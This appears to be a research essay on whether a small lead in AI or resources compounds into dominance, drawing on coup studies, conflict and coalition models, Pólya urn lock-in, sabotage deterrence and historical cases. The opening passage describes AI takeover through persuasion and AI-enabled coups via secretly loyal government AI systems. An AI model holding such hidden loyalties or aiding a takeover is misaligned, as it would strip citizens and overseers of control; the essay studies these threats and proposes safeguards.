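Kokotajlo thinks an AI system would be far more likely to take over through politics, persuasion and ideology than through war. Someone who gains command of a government doesn't have to build an army, because the government already has one. Davidson and his colleagues Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

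Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, the Soviet defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service tried to take over the government. On paper, they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. But their troops never stormed the Russian parliament building, partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever controlled them, such refusals could no longer stop a coup.

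Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could make the government's AI systems personally loyal. A company could also build a secret loyalty into systems that the government buys from it. Even without such loyalty, a few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

They would not have to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, explains that officers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. A small group that looks certain to win may therefore meet little resistance, much as Cortés gained allies when he seemed to be winning.

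A small lead in AI could matter a great deal if a government buys its military AI from whichever company is a few months ahead, because that company would gain access to a part of the state that it could never have bought. Davidson estimated that a company that builds its own factories would have less than half a percent of the world's physical capital. The US federal government, by contrast, spends nearly a quarter of the country's output, or about 6 percent of world output.

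The argument depends on governments handing much of the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems that few people can check. Armies usually test new equipment for years, and buying from several companies would make a government less vulnerable to a secret loyalty in one company's systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards such as inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties and designing them to refuse to help with a coup.

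Even a successful coup would give the group control of only one country and, at most, that country's share of the world's resources. Other governments would still have their own armies.

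## Whether rivals combine against the leader

An actor with slightly more soldiers, money or computing power than its rival may be almost certain to defeat it, or barely more likely to win than to lose. Economists describe the difference with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the resources each side commits to a conflict into its chance of winning. In the most common version, a side that commits x against an opponent's y wins with probability

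x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is. If the leader commits 55 units and the follower 45, the leader wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 60 percent when m is 2, and 88 percent when m is 10. As m increases further, the larger side's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares this formula, which depends on the ratio of the two sides' forces, with one that depends on the difference between them:

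1 / (1 + exp(k × (y − x)))

Here k measures decisiveness. If k is 0.04, a side with 55 units again beats a side with 45 about 60 percent of the time. If both sides become ten times as large, the ratio formula still gives 60 percent, but the difference formula gives 98 percent. Under the difference formula, then, the larger of two rivals could become nearly sure to win even if their shares of control never change.

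Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit battles on open ground between fully informed armies whose weapons keep working. He expects the difference formula to fit wars in which the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives each formula from its own set of axioms, so logic alone can't tell us which to use. Researchers have rarely estimated either formula from data on real wars.

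### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Both formulas depend only on what each side commits to the fight, and a poorer side may commit a larger share of its resources. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that smaller or poorer contenders often gain ground on larger ones for this reason.

In Heley's (2022) reconstruction of the model, which has the same title, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the ratio formula determines each side's share.

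Suppose the leader has 55 units, the follower has 45, m is 1, and each unit of productive effort adds one unit to the pool. A unit spent on fighting shrinks the pool by the same amount whoever spends it, and when both sides are fighting equally hard, it wins either side the same extra share. Both therefore spend the same amount on fighting, which works out at 25 units each. The leader produces 30 units, the follower produces 20, and they split the 50 equally. The follower's share has risen from 45 to 50 percent, but both sides are much poorer than if neither had fought.

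Solving the same equations for other values of m gives the leader's share of income after the fight:

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader starts with 55% | Leader starts with 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 85% |
| 10 | 52% | 95% |
| 20 | 71% | 98% |

Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains share only if conflict is decisive enough, as measured by m. In this example, a leader that starts with 80 percent of the resources gains share once m is just over 3, but one that starts with 55 percent gains only when m is above about 11. A follower therefore benefits most from the paradox of power, in which the poorer side gains on the richer, when it is only slightly behind. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in the laboratory and found support for the paradox.

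A follower that cares less about the prize may not fight at all. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, which uses the difference formula with k at 0.04, winning is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits 66 units, while the second commits nothing and settles for the 7 percent it can keep without resisting, because fighting back would use up more than it gained.

*When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) finds a similar pattern when two players interact repeatedly. In each round, a player can either enlarge their shared pie or try to take some of the other player's share. If both try to take, neither succeeds.

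Suppose the pie is 100 units, the leader owns 60 percent, and each round a player can either add 2 units to the pie or take one percentage point of it from the other player. The follower would get 0.8 units from enlarging the pie and about 1 from taking, so it takes. The leader gets 1.2 units from enlarging the pie and loses about 1 by leaving its share undefended, so it keeps enlarging. After five rounds, the pie has grown to 110 and the leader's share has fallen to 55 percent. The leader now gains more from defending its share than from growth, so both players compete from then on and the pie stops growing. Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that this happens even when the players are patient.

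Both models depend on rivals being able to capture the leader's output. That is realistic for territory, votes or a shared market, but less so for a company's chips and unpublished algorithms, which rivals can't benefit from unless they copy or steal them.

### Coalitions and the fear of being next

Rivals can also fight together. Suppose the leader has 40 units, each of three rivals has 20, and m is 10. The leader would beat any one of them 99.9 percent of the time, but the three together would beat the leader 98 percent of the time.

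Jessica Taylor's theorems about coalitions describe what a group can win once it has formed. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, ask which groups will form when members can turn on each other afterward. In their model, each actor has a fixed amount of power, and nobody can make a binding promise. Any group with more than half of the total power can permanently expel everyone else. Those who remain divide all the resources in proportion to their power, so each would like to share with as few others as possible.

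If three actors have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could expel the third. But if the two weaker actors expelled the strongest, the actor with 4 would have more than half of the remaining power and would expel the actor with 3. Knowing this, the weakest actor refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

Adding a fourth actor changes the result in different ways:

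| Powers | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The three weaker actors expel the strongest |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | The three stronger actors expel the weakest |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | The strongest expels everyone else |

If four actors have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest can't find partners, because it is stronger than any two of the others combined and would expel them later. The other three know they are safe with each other, so together they expel it. If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the actor with 7 would dominate the two weaker ones without the strongest actor there. The actors with 4 and 7 are together stronger than the actor with 10, so they can safely keep it as a partner.

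A leader therefore loses the most in the model when it is well ahead of each rival but has less than half of the total power. Against rivals with powers of 3, 4 and 5, an actor with a power of 11 has 48 percent of the total and loses everything, while an actor with a power of 13 has 52 percent and takes everything. In this model, a small gain in power is worth far more at the halfway mark than anywhere else.

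Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an actor might gain by giving up weapons. If the actor with 10 could permanently cut its power to 4.5, the actor with 5 would become the strongest. The other three would expel that actor instead, and the former leader would get 39 percent of the resources. A government trying to reassure its neighbors might limit its own forces for the same reason, but it would have to convince them that it couldn't rebuild quickly.

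The assumption that the larger group always wins matters here. If m is 1, a coalition with 12 units beats a leader with 10 only 55 percent of the time. At those odds, the three weaker actors might prefer to leave the leader alone. Defeated states also usually survive and can join a later alliance, which gives the winners more reason to be careful.

### Fifty-one against forty-nine

The fear of being next also matters for Davidson's argument that a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest. In his Forethought essay, he imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody outgrow anyone.

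The model by Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that the splitting would stop earlier. In it, when members have nearly equal power, a coalition is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63. A group of four is unstable because three members could expel the fourth and then be safe. Groups of five and six are unstable too, since three members may have more than half of the power. A group of seven is stable because a majority needs at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last.

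Davidson's bloc of 51 would not be stable under these rules, since 31 of its members could expel the other 20. But a group of 63 could expel the other 37 and then stay together. No smaller majority within the 63 would be stable, so members would not turn on each other for fear of being expelled in a later split.

Real blocs can't rely on having an exact number of members to stay stable. Acemoglu and colleagues note that adding or removing a single member makes a stable coalition unstable, and countries differ greatly in size.

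Davidson gives four reasons why the danger of a further split might not hold a bloc back:

- Its members might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might unite them, and no smaller group would have an equally good reason to exclude the others.
- They might use AI to make binding promises never to split.
- The bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

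He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The one about government is strong, but it applies only to a country that produces more than half of world output by itself. The United States and its allies have no common government that could stop a member from leaving. A shared ideology is a less reliable bond than a common government. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together until 1945 and were rivals within two or three years, though a common enemy had united them more than common beliefs had.

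Binding promises could hold a leading bloc together or allow many weak rivals to unite against it. If the actors with 3 and 4 could make a binding promise never to turn on each other, they could safely expel the one with 5.

### Where long struggles for power end

Other models follow the distribution of power over many rounds of conflict. *Mean field model of a game for power* (Karataieva, Koshmanenko and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every player fights all the others. In each round, a player loses a larger fraction of its power if its opponents are strong or if it is very willing to fight. The model then scales everyone's power up so that the total stays constant.

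When two players are both fully willing to fight, the ratio of their shares squares every round. A leader that starts with 55 percent has 60 percent after one round, 69 after two, 83 after three, 96 after four and 99.8 after five. Karataieva and colleagues prove that with more than two such players, the strongest at the start also ends up with everything, no matter how small its lead.

Unequal willingness to fight can reverse this. In the two-player case, the leader wins only if its share of the power is larger than its share of the two players' combined willingness to fight. A leader that has 55 percent of the power but is one and a half times as willing to fight as its rival has 60 percent of the combined willingness, so it eventually loses everything. In Hirshleifer's model the follower gains by fighting harder, but in this one fighting mostly weakens the fighter. Players in this model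 also cannot form alliances or rebuild lost strength.

In *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024), players choose how much power to build. Power decays unless they use resources to maintain it, and each unit takes more resources to build quickly than slowly. The players compete for a prize under the difference formula. An extra unit of power raises a player's chance of winning, p, by k × p × (1 − p), so it helps most in a close contest.

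He finds that power settles into one of three patterns: all players hold equal amounts, a few share it equally, or one holds it all. An example with three players shows how the starting point can determine which pattern results. The table sets k to 1 and assumes that maintaining an extra unit of power costs 0.12.

| Chances of winning at the start | Gain from an extra unit of power | Where power ends up |
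|---|---|---|
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.22 for each | Shared by all three |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 | Shared by the two leaders |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09 | Held by one player |

Players who gain more than 0.12 keep building power, and the others let theirs decay. A large lead therefore grows into dominance because the rivals stop investing, while a small lead over two close rivals doesn't because all three keep investing.

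Extra power also helps a player less when there are more players. One more unit raises a player's chance of winning by 0.25 between two equals, but by only 0.01 among a hundred. If each unit of power takes 0.05 to maintain, up to 18 equal players can all keep up. In a larger group, some eventually drop out. A single ruler or a small enough group of rulers can stay in power however large the society becomes, and Papazyan concludes that unregulated competition in large societies puts power in the hands of a few. His results assume that the players don't look far ahead. If they are patient enough, only equal sharing is stable, because the loss from catching up is temporary while the benefit lasts.

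In Papazyan's model, a leader can't suddenly outrun close rivals because rapid growth in power takes a lot of resources. An intelligence explosion would let the leader grow rapidly with fewer resources than anyone else would need, so close rivals would be much less protected.

*Ruling the Roost* (2024) gives some evidence about how people behave in such struggles, from an experiment in which groups of six competed for chickens. It compares versions of the game with and without patronage, the practice of rewarding supporters. With patronage, the top player won almost half the chickens on average and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without it, the top player won 20 percent and the bottom player 13 percent, and winning a chicken made a player less likely to win more. Even with patronage, power was less concentrated than the theory predicted.

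### How often states have balanced

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will join forces or arm themselves against any state that threatens to dominate them. For example, a series of European coalitions fought France from 1792, and the last defeated Napoleon in 1815.

But most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), the political scientist William Wohlforth and his colleagues examined eight other international systems spanning more than 2,000 years. They found that balancing often failed and that one state frequently came to dominate. Their results contradict any theory that international systems naturally tend toward balance.

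Ancient China is a clear example of a leader overcoming alliances against it. In the third century BC, seven major states competed for control of the country. Qin was the strongest, and the other six formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke these apart with bribes and separate deals. It conquered its last rivals between 230 and 221 BC and became the first state to rule all of China.

When rivals fail to combine against a leader, Wohlforth and colleagues attribute it partly to the temptation to let others do the fighting. A state that stays out of an alliance saves its own soldiers and still benefits if the alliance wins. States may also fear a neighbor more than a distant leader, or recognize the danger too late. The outcome also depended on whether the leader could tax and administer the land it conquered. Leaders that couldn't gained little strength from their conquests and often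 lost them again.

The study is strong evidence against relying on rivals to unite automatically, although eight systems are a small sample and historians can disagree about which states were trying to balance. It doesn't show that small leads usually grow, since many leading states never came to dominate, and Wohlforth and colleagues do not think balancing was the main reason they didn't.

An AI leader might meet even less resistance. Davidson points out that a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms, although he deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. The country's rivals might also be getting richer and see little reason to form an alliance until it was too late.

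### Attacking before it is too late

A follower that does see the danger may attack while it still has a chance. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explains why two states might fight even if both know that a peaceful deal would leave them better off. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep its promise once it is stronger.

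Suppose two states divide an income of 1 each year, and both value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. An income of 1 every year is then worth 10 today. War destroys a tenth of all income, starting this year, and the winner keeps the rest. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 to the declining state. The rising state can offer at most this year's entire income, which is worth 1, to keep the peace. From next year on, it has no reason to give up more than its rival could win by fighting then, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.4 today. The declining state attacks because peace is worth at most 3.4 to it, less than the 5.4 it expects from fighting now.

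If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only from 60 to 55 percent, peace could be worth up to 5.5 to it, and the rising state could offer it enough to prevent an attack. When power shifts slowly, the two states can bargain every year. The faster a lead in AI turns into military power, the stronger the follower's reason to attack first, as long as it can see what is happening.

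Even so, governments have often held back. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but didn't, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel, by contrast, bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An attack on Iraq was much less dangerous for Israel than a war with China would have been for the United States.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from trying to dominate through AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and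 could go as far as bombing data centers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this situation, because large data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage. They also argue that rivals would have reason to act whether the leader was likely to succeed or to lose control of its AI. To make the threat more stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centers away from cities and allow some inspection of AI projects.

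Critics, including the analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in a commentary for RAND, doubt that sabotage would deter states as nuclear weapons do. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the leader is dominant, when rivals can only guess how close it is. A breakthrough in algorithms may not require new buildings that a satellite could see. A government that guesses wrong could start a war over an ordinary commercial project or fail to act against a dangerous one.

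It is also unclear how much time sabotage would gain. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. A delay that short would matter little against a leader who was years ahead, but it could erase an AI company's lead of a few months if the sabotage didn't also slow the follower.

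## How much depends on chance

A leader can also lose its advantage by chance. An expensive training run may fail, or a rival's researchers may happen to try the right idea first. In most of the growth models so far, the same starting positions always lead to the same result. Once we include chance, we have to ask how often the actor that starts slightly ahead finishes ahead, and how often it ends up with everything.

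### Drawing from an urn

The simplest model of success that breeds success is the *Pólya urn*, which is about a century old. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of black and white balls, then puts it back along with another ball of the same color. If each color stands for an actor and each ball for a unit of control, such as a customer or a contract, an actor's chance of gaining each new unit equals its current share.

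Suppose the leader has 55 units and the follower has 45. The next unit leaves the leader with either 56 or 55 units out of 101, and the probability-weighted average of those shares is still exactly 55 percent, so the leader's expected share never changes. Its actual share moves by less and less because each new unit is a smaller part of the total. It eventually settles at a random level, usually between 45 and 65 percent. About 16 percent of the time, the leader ends up with less than half.

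If the two actors start with 11 and 9 units, the leader again has 55 percent, but it now ends up with less than half about one time in three. Luck matters more because each unit is a larger share of the total.

The urn is an example of *path dependence*, in which early events, including chance ones, affect the long-run outcome. If both actors start with a single unit, every final share is equally likely. Whoever wins the first draw leads by two units to one. *First Passage Properties of the Pólya Urn Process* (Antal, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2010) shows that the other actor then has only a 50 percent chance of ever catching up. If each unit were equally likely to go to either actor, regardless of who was ahead, the actor behind would always catch up eventually.

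A leader is more likely to be caught at some point than to finish behind. *The dominating colour of an infinite Pólya urn model* (2015) gives a formula in which the chance that the follower ever catches up is twice the chance that the leader ends up below half, because once the two are level, each is equally likely to finish ahead. If the leader starts with 55 units and the follower with 45, the follower has about a 32 percent chance of catching up and about a 16 percent chance of finishing ahead.

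Antal and colleagues also find that the follower has a good chance of catching up only if the leader's advantage is no larger than about the square root of the total number of units. A lead of 55 to 45 is at this limit, since the gap is 10 and the square root of 100 is 10. With 550 units against 450, the gap is about three times the square root, and the leader ends up with less than half of the total in fewer than one in a thousand tries.

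How safe a 55 percent share is depends on how large the units are. An AI company that wins customers one at a time has millions of units, and this kind of luck will hardly affect it. A company whose position depends on three or four government contracts, or on a few major discoveries, could easily lose its lead by chance.

### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur studied products that become more useful as more people use them. In his 1989 model, half of the customers naturally prefer product A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each customer's preference counts for as much as 20 extra users. Once A has over 20 more users than B, every later customer buys A, including those who prefer B.

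Until then, the difference in users between the two products rises and falls at random. If neither starts ahead, each has a 50 percent chance of taking over the market. If A starts 10 users ahead, its chance is about 74 percent.

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes a more general version of the urn model that Arthur used for competing technologies. In a common form, an actor's chance of getting the next unit is proportional to its size raised to a power β. If β is 2, a leader with 55 units to a rival's 45 has a 60 percent chance of getting the next one, which is higher than its 55 percent share.

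In terms of the growth rule, β is 1 + e. If β is below 1, equally effective actors end up with equal shares, whatever happened at the start. If β is exactly 1, the process is the ordinary urn, and shares settle at random levels. If β is above 1, one actor eventually gets every new unit, so its share approaches 100 percent, and chance helps decide which actor that is.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky also quote an approximate formula for the leader's chance of winning when two actors are equally effective. It gives these results:

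| Starting units | β = 1: leader ends above half | β = 1.5: leader takes nearly everything | β = 2: leader takes nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 against 9 | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| 55 against 45 | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| 550 against 450 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Increasing returns therefore make a small lead more reliable, because the leader soon gets too far ahead for bad luck to matter. They also make the result far more extreme. An unlucky leader might finish with 48 percent when β is 1, but it finishes with almost nothing when β is 2.

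Very strong feedback can decide the competition immediately. If each additional unit makes an actor 2.7 times as attractive, an actor with 6 units facing two rivals with 4 each has about a 68 percent chance of winning every unit from then on.

But the winner isn't always obvious early. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines the unusual cases in which a monopoly forms late. In these cases, if the eventual winner has much stronger feedback than its rival, the rival typically gets most of the early units and then suddenly gets no more. So the frequent changes of leader among AI models since 2024 don't rule out one company later taking over.

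### When one actor is better than the other

Real competitors also differ in skill. Suppose one actor is 10 percent more effective, so that with equal stocks it is 1.1 times as likely as its rival to get the next unit. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) reports that the more skilled actor always ends up ahead if β is 1 or less, but that the less skilled actor can win permanently if β is above 1.

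How often the more effective actor wins depends on how much each side has at the start. When β is 2 and each side starts with one unit, an actor that is 10 percent more effective takes nearly everything only about 55 percent of the time. Even an actor that is twice as effective loses one time in five. If both sides start with 100 units, the actor with the 10 percent advantage wins about 88 percent of the time, because a short run of luck can't put its rival far ahead.

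When β is 1, the more skilled actor is certain to win, but it may take a very long time. Jiang, Sun and colleagues simulated two actors in *On the Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*. Each started with one unit, and one was 10 percent more effective. In one run, the better actor fell behind early and took the lead for good only after the two had gained 69,426 more units between them.

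Suppose early luck leaves the less skilled of two actors with three times its rival's resources. Both then grow exponentially, and the rival's growth rate is only 10 percent higher. By the time the rival catches up, the less skilled actor has multiplied its own resources about 59,000 times. Few companies or countries will ever grow that much, so in practice the early luck would decide which actor stays ahead.

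Waits this long are not rare in the model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues prove that when the better actor has this 10 percent advantage and starts with one unit, making the period a thousand times longer at most halves the chance that the competition is still open. Without feedback from size, that chance would halve about every 300 units. They call this the "struggle of the fittest" and point out that a skilled competitor may run out of money or give up before its advantage shows.

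It is also hard to know which competitor is better while this is happening. A company that has grown quickly may have better researchers, or it may just have been lucky with its first few products. Investors who can't tell the difference may give more money to the lucky one, which strengthens the feedback.

### Many small bets or one large bet

In the urn, nobody loses what they already have, but in a conflict, one side gains what the other loses. Suppose two actors start with 55 and 45 units and repeatedly bet one unit against each other until one has none left. The units represent control, and the chance of winning each bet represents intelligence.

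With even odds on each bet, the larger actor wins everything exactly 55 percent of the time, so its small lead in control gives it only a slightly better chance. If it also has a 51 percent chance of winning each bet, it wins everything 91 percent of the time. If the smaller actor has the 51 percent chance instead, the smaller actor wins everything 85 percent of the time.

In this game, a very small but lasting edge in skill outweighs a larger lead in resources. The smaller actor would need only a 50.1 percent chance of winning each bet to be as likely as the larger one to win the game.

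The size of the bets makes a great difference, though.

| Size of each bet | Even odds: larger actor wins everything | Larger actor has the 51% chance and wins everything | Smaller actor has the 51% chance and wins everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| 1 unit | 55% | 91% | 85% |
| 0.1 units | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The edge in skill is reliable only over many bets, because luck then averages out. With one-unit bets and a 51 percent chance of winning each one, the game lasts about 2,000 bets on average. A company that competes for thousands of contracts a year could get through that many quickly. Two states that fight a major war once in a generation could not, and each war would be a much larger bet.

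The less skilled side should therefore prefer a few large bets. A smaller actor that wins 49 percent of its bets has a 9 percent chance of winning everything with one-unit bets, but a 35 percent chance with five-unit bets. So a follower that is slowly losing has another reason to risk a war.

The odds in these bets never change, but power often makes it easier to win more power. *Power Accretion in Social Systems* (Santalla, Koroutchev and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of the power. Each round, one player stakes a fixed fraction of its power and the other has to match the stake. One player eventually gets all the power, and which one depends mostly on the early rounds.

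A player with 55 percent of the power gains power on average each round, but the typical swing from luck is ten times the expected gain. By a rough calculation, this player ends up with all the power about two-thirds of the time if players stake 10 percent of their power each round, and about 92 percent of the time if they stake 1 percent.

Santalla and colleagues also placed many players in a ring and let them bet only with their neighbors. About a third of the players ended up with nearly all the power, each with powerless players on both sides. The powerless players could no longer match large bets, so the powerful ones could not compete with each other. A tax that took the same fraction of power from everyone and divided it equally also prevented concentration if it was high enough relative to the stakes.

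### Skill that doesn't last

All of these calculations treat skill as permanent. *Prediction & Prevention of Disproportionally Dominant Agents* (Lera, Pentland and Sornette, 2020) examines a case where it wasn't, on the trading platform eToro. Users there can automatically copy other users' trades, and traders with many followers attract more. The paper estimates each trader's fitness from how quickly they gained new followers relative to how many they already had.

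Lera and colleagues' theory predicts that a few traders will keep a fixed share of all followers, however large the platform becomes, if most traders have low fitness and only a few have high fitness. The platform entered this condition in early May 2013 and left it in late June without any intervention. The researchers suggest that some traders had only seemed skilled because of a lucky streak, and that their appeal faded before they could dominate.

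They warn that slower markets might not correct themselves like this, especially if a dominant firm can use its size to become fitter, for example by buying its competitors. An AI company that uses its best model to build the next one would be in the same position. In their model, taking followers from the most popular traders helps only briefly, because new ones soon take their place. Making the weaker traders fitter works better.

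### Experiments with random head starts

Luck is hard to measure from history alone, since history happens only once. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got around this by creating several copies of a music market. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

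In a music download experiment, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, when people could see how often others had downloaded each song. These people were split into eight groups that each saw only their own group's counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose without seeing the counts came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

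Salganik and Watts later reversed the rankings shown to some visitors, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false rankings made many songs succeed or fail. But the very best songs gradually recovered, as the urn models predict when the difference in quality is large.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a news website, in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues assigned first votes at random. Comments that started with an extra positive vote went on to get more positive votes than the others. Comments that started with a negative vote attracted more negative votes, but they attracted even more positive ones, so readers roughly canceled the bad start.

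Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested the same idea in 2014 with money and status. They gave donations to a random half of 200 new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, good ratings to product reviewers, awards to Wikipedia editors, and signatures to online petitions. In all four cases, those who received early help did better afterward than those who didn't.

However, larger gifts helped barely more than small ones. If β were above 1 in these settings, a larger head start should have produced a much larger gap. The results look more like diminishing returns, in which a first success gets someone noticed and later ones add less. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that arbitrary advantages contribute less to inequality than many researchers had thought.

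These experiments are good evidence that random success can cause more success. They are weaker evidence about struggles for power, because a song's popularity doesn't stop people from hearing other songs.

### Near misses in research funding

Grants are closer to the question of control, since researchers can use one grant to help win others. In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one. Their review scores were nearly identical, so who won was close to random. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding.

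*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives two reasons for such gaps: winners have more resources to spend on further applications, and losers stop competing. The second resembles Papazyan's model, in which a leader becomes dominant because its rivals no longer find it worthwhile to keep up.

British results suggest that a lead in money can grow without any lead in ability. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* finds that early-career medical researchers who won a grant went on to receive more research income, but that their academic output was otherwise no different overall. (Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who didn't.)

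American results suggest the opposite. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares applicants who narrowly won funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, with those who narrowly missed it. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less from the agency in the first five years. In the next five years, the funding gap disappeared, and the near misses went on to publish more influential work than the winners.

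More of the near misses had left the system by then, and those who stayed may have been unusually determined, but the researchers found that this could explain only part of their advantage. So whether an early accident compounds seems to depend a lot on whether the loser keeps trying and can still get funding. A trailing AI company whose investors leave after one bad year is like the Dutch applicants who gave up.

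### The argument over keyboards

The best-known historical example of lock-in by chance is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that it had won because of early accidents. Offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew how to use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it, although in US Navy experiments that David cited, its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

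Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that QWERTY was not clearly worse. They found that the Navy had designed its experiments badly and that Dvorak had probably taken part in them. In a more careful government test in 1956, ten typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. When QWERTY typists also received extra training, they improved more than the Dvorak typists did. Other studies found Dvorak's layout only a few percent faster.

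Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more broadly that markets should rarely stay locked into something much worse than the alternative, because if a rival product is much better, someone can make money by helping people switch, for example by paying for their training. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels note in *The fair reward problem* (2019) that Google launched in 1997, when other search engines were already well established, and became the most popular one in less than three years.

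Their evidence is a strong reply to the claim that chance preserved a bad keyboard, but it is much weaker evidence that chance doesn't decide who wins. If two keyboards are equally good, an accident can still give one of them the whole market, and nobody will have a reason to switch. The same could happen with two nearly equal AI companies, and the winner could have far too much power even if it were no worse than the loser.

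Switching is also much easier in some cases than in others. Anyone can try a new search engine in a few seconds, while a typist needs weeks to learn a new keyboard layout. A government whose army depends on one company's AI might need years to replace that AI, and the company might try to prevent the switch.

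## Whether a leader can hold on to what it has

A lead can compound only while the leader stays united. An actor that grows 2 percent a year faster than its rival doubles its relative size in 35 years. If it splits once during those years into two equal, independent parts, each part ends up no larger relative to the rival than the whole was at the start.

A split does more damage if growth speeds up with size. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is one and a half times as large as its rival. If the leader then splits in two, each half is three-quarters as large as the rival and grows three-quarters as fast, so both halves fall further behind every year.

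### How leaders have lost power

Charlemagne ruled most of western Europe when he died in 814, and in 843 three of his grandsons divided the empire between them. If a family splits its holdings between two heirs every 30 years, those holdings have to grow 2.3 percent a year faster than its rivals' for each branch to keep up. With three heirs, they have to grow 3.7 percent faster. In 127 BC, Emperor Wu of China used this effect against the kings under him by having them divide their lands among all their sons. Their kingdoms soon became too small to threaten his dynasty.

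Many European families left nearly everything to the eldest son, which kept the estate whole but gave younger brothers a reason to fight for it. Unclear rules of succession are worse. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought a four-year war over who should succeed him. Kublai won, but the western parts of the empire went on to govern themselves.

Leaders also depend on people with their own interests. The British East India Company gained control of Bengal after 1757, and many of its employees came home rich from trading on their own account. By 1772 the company itself was so short of money that it had to ask the British government for a loan.

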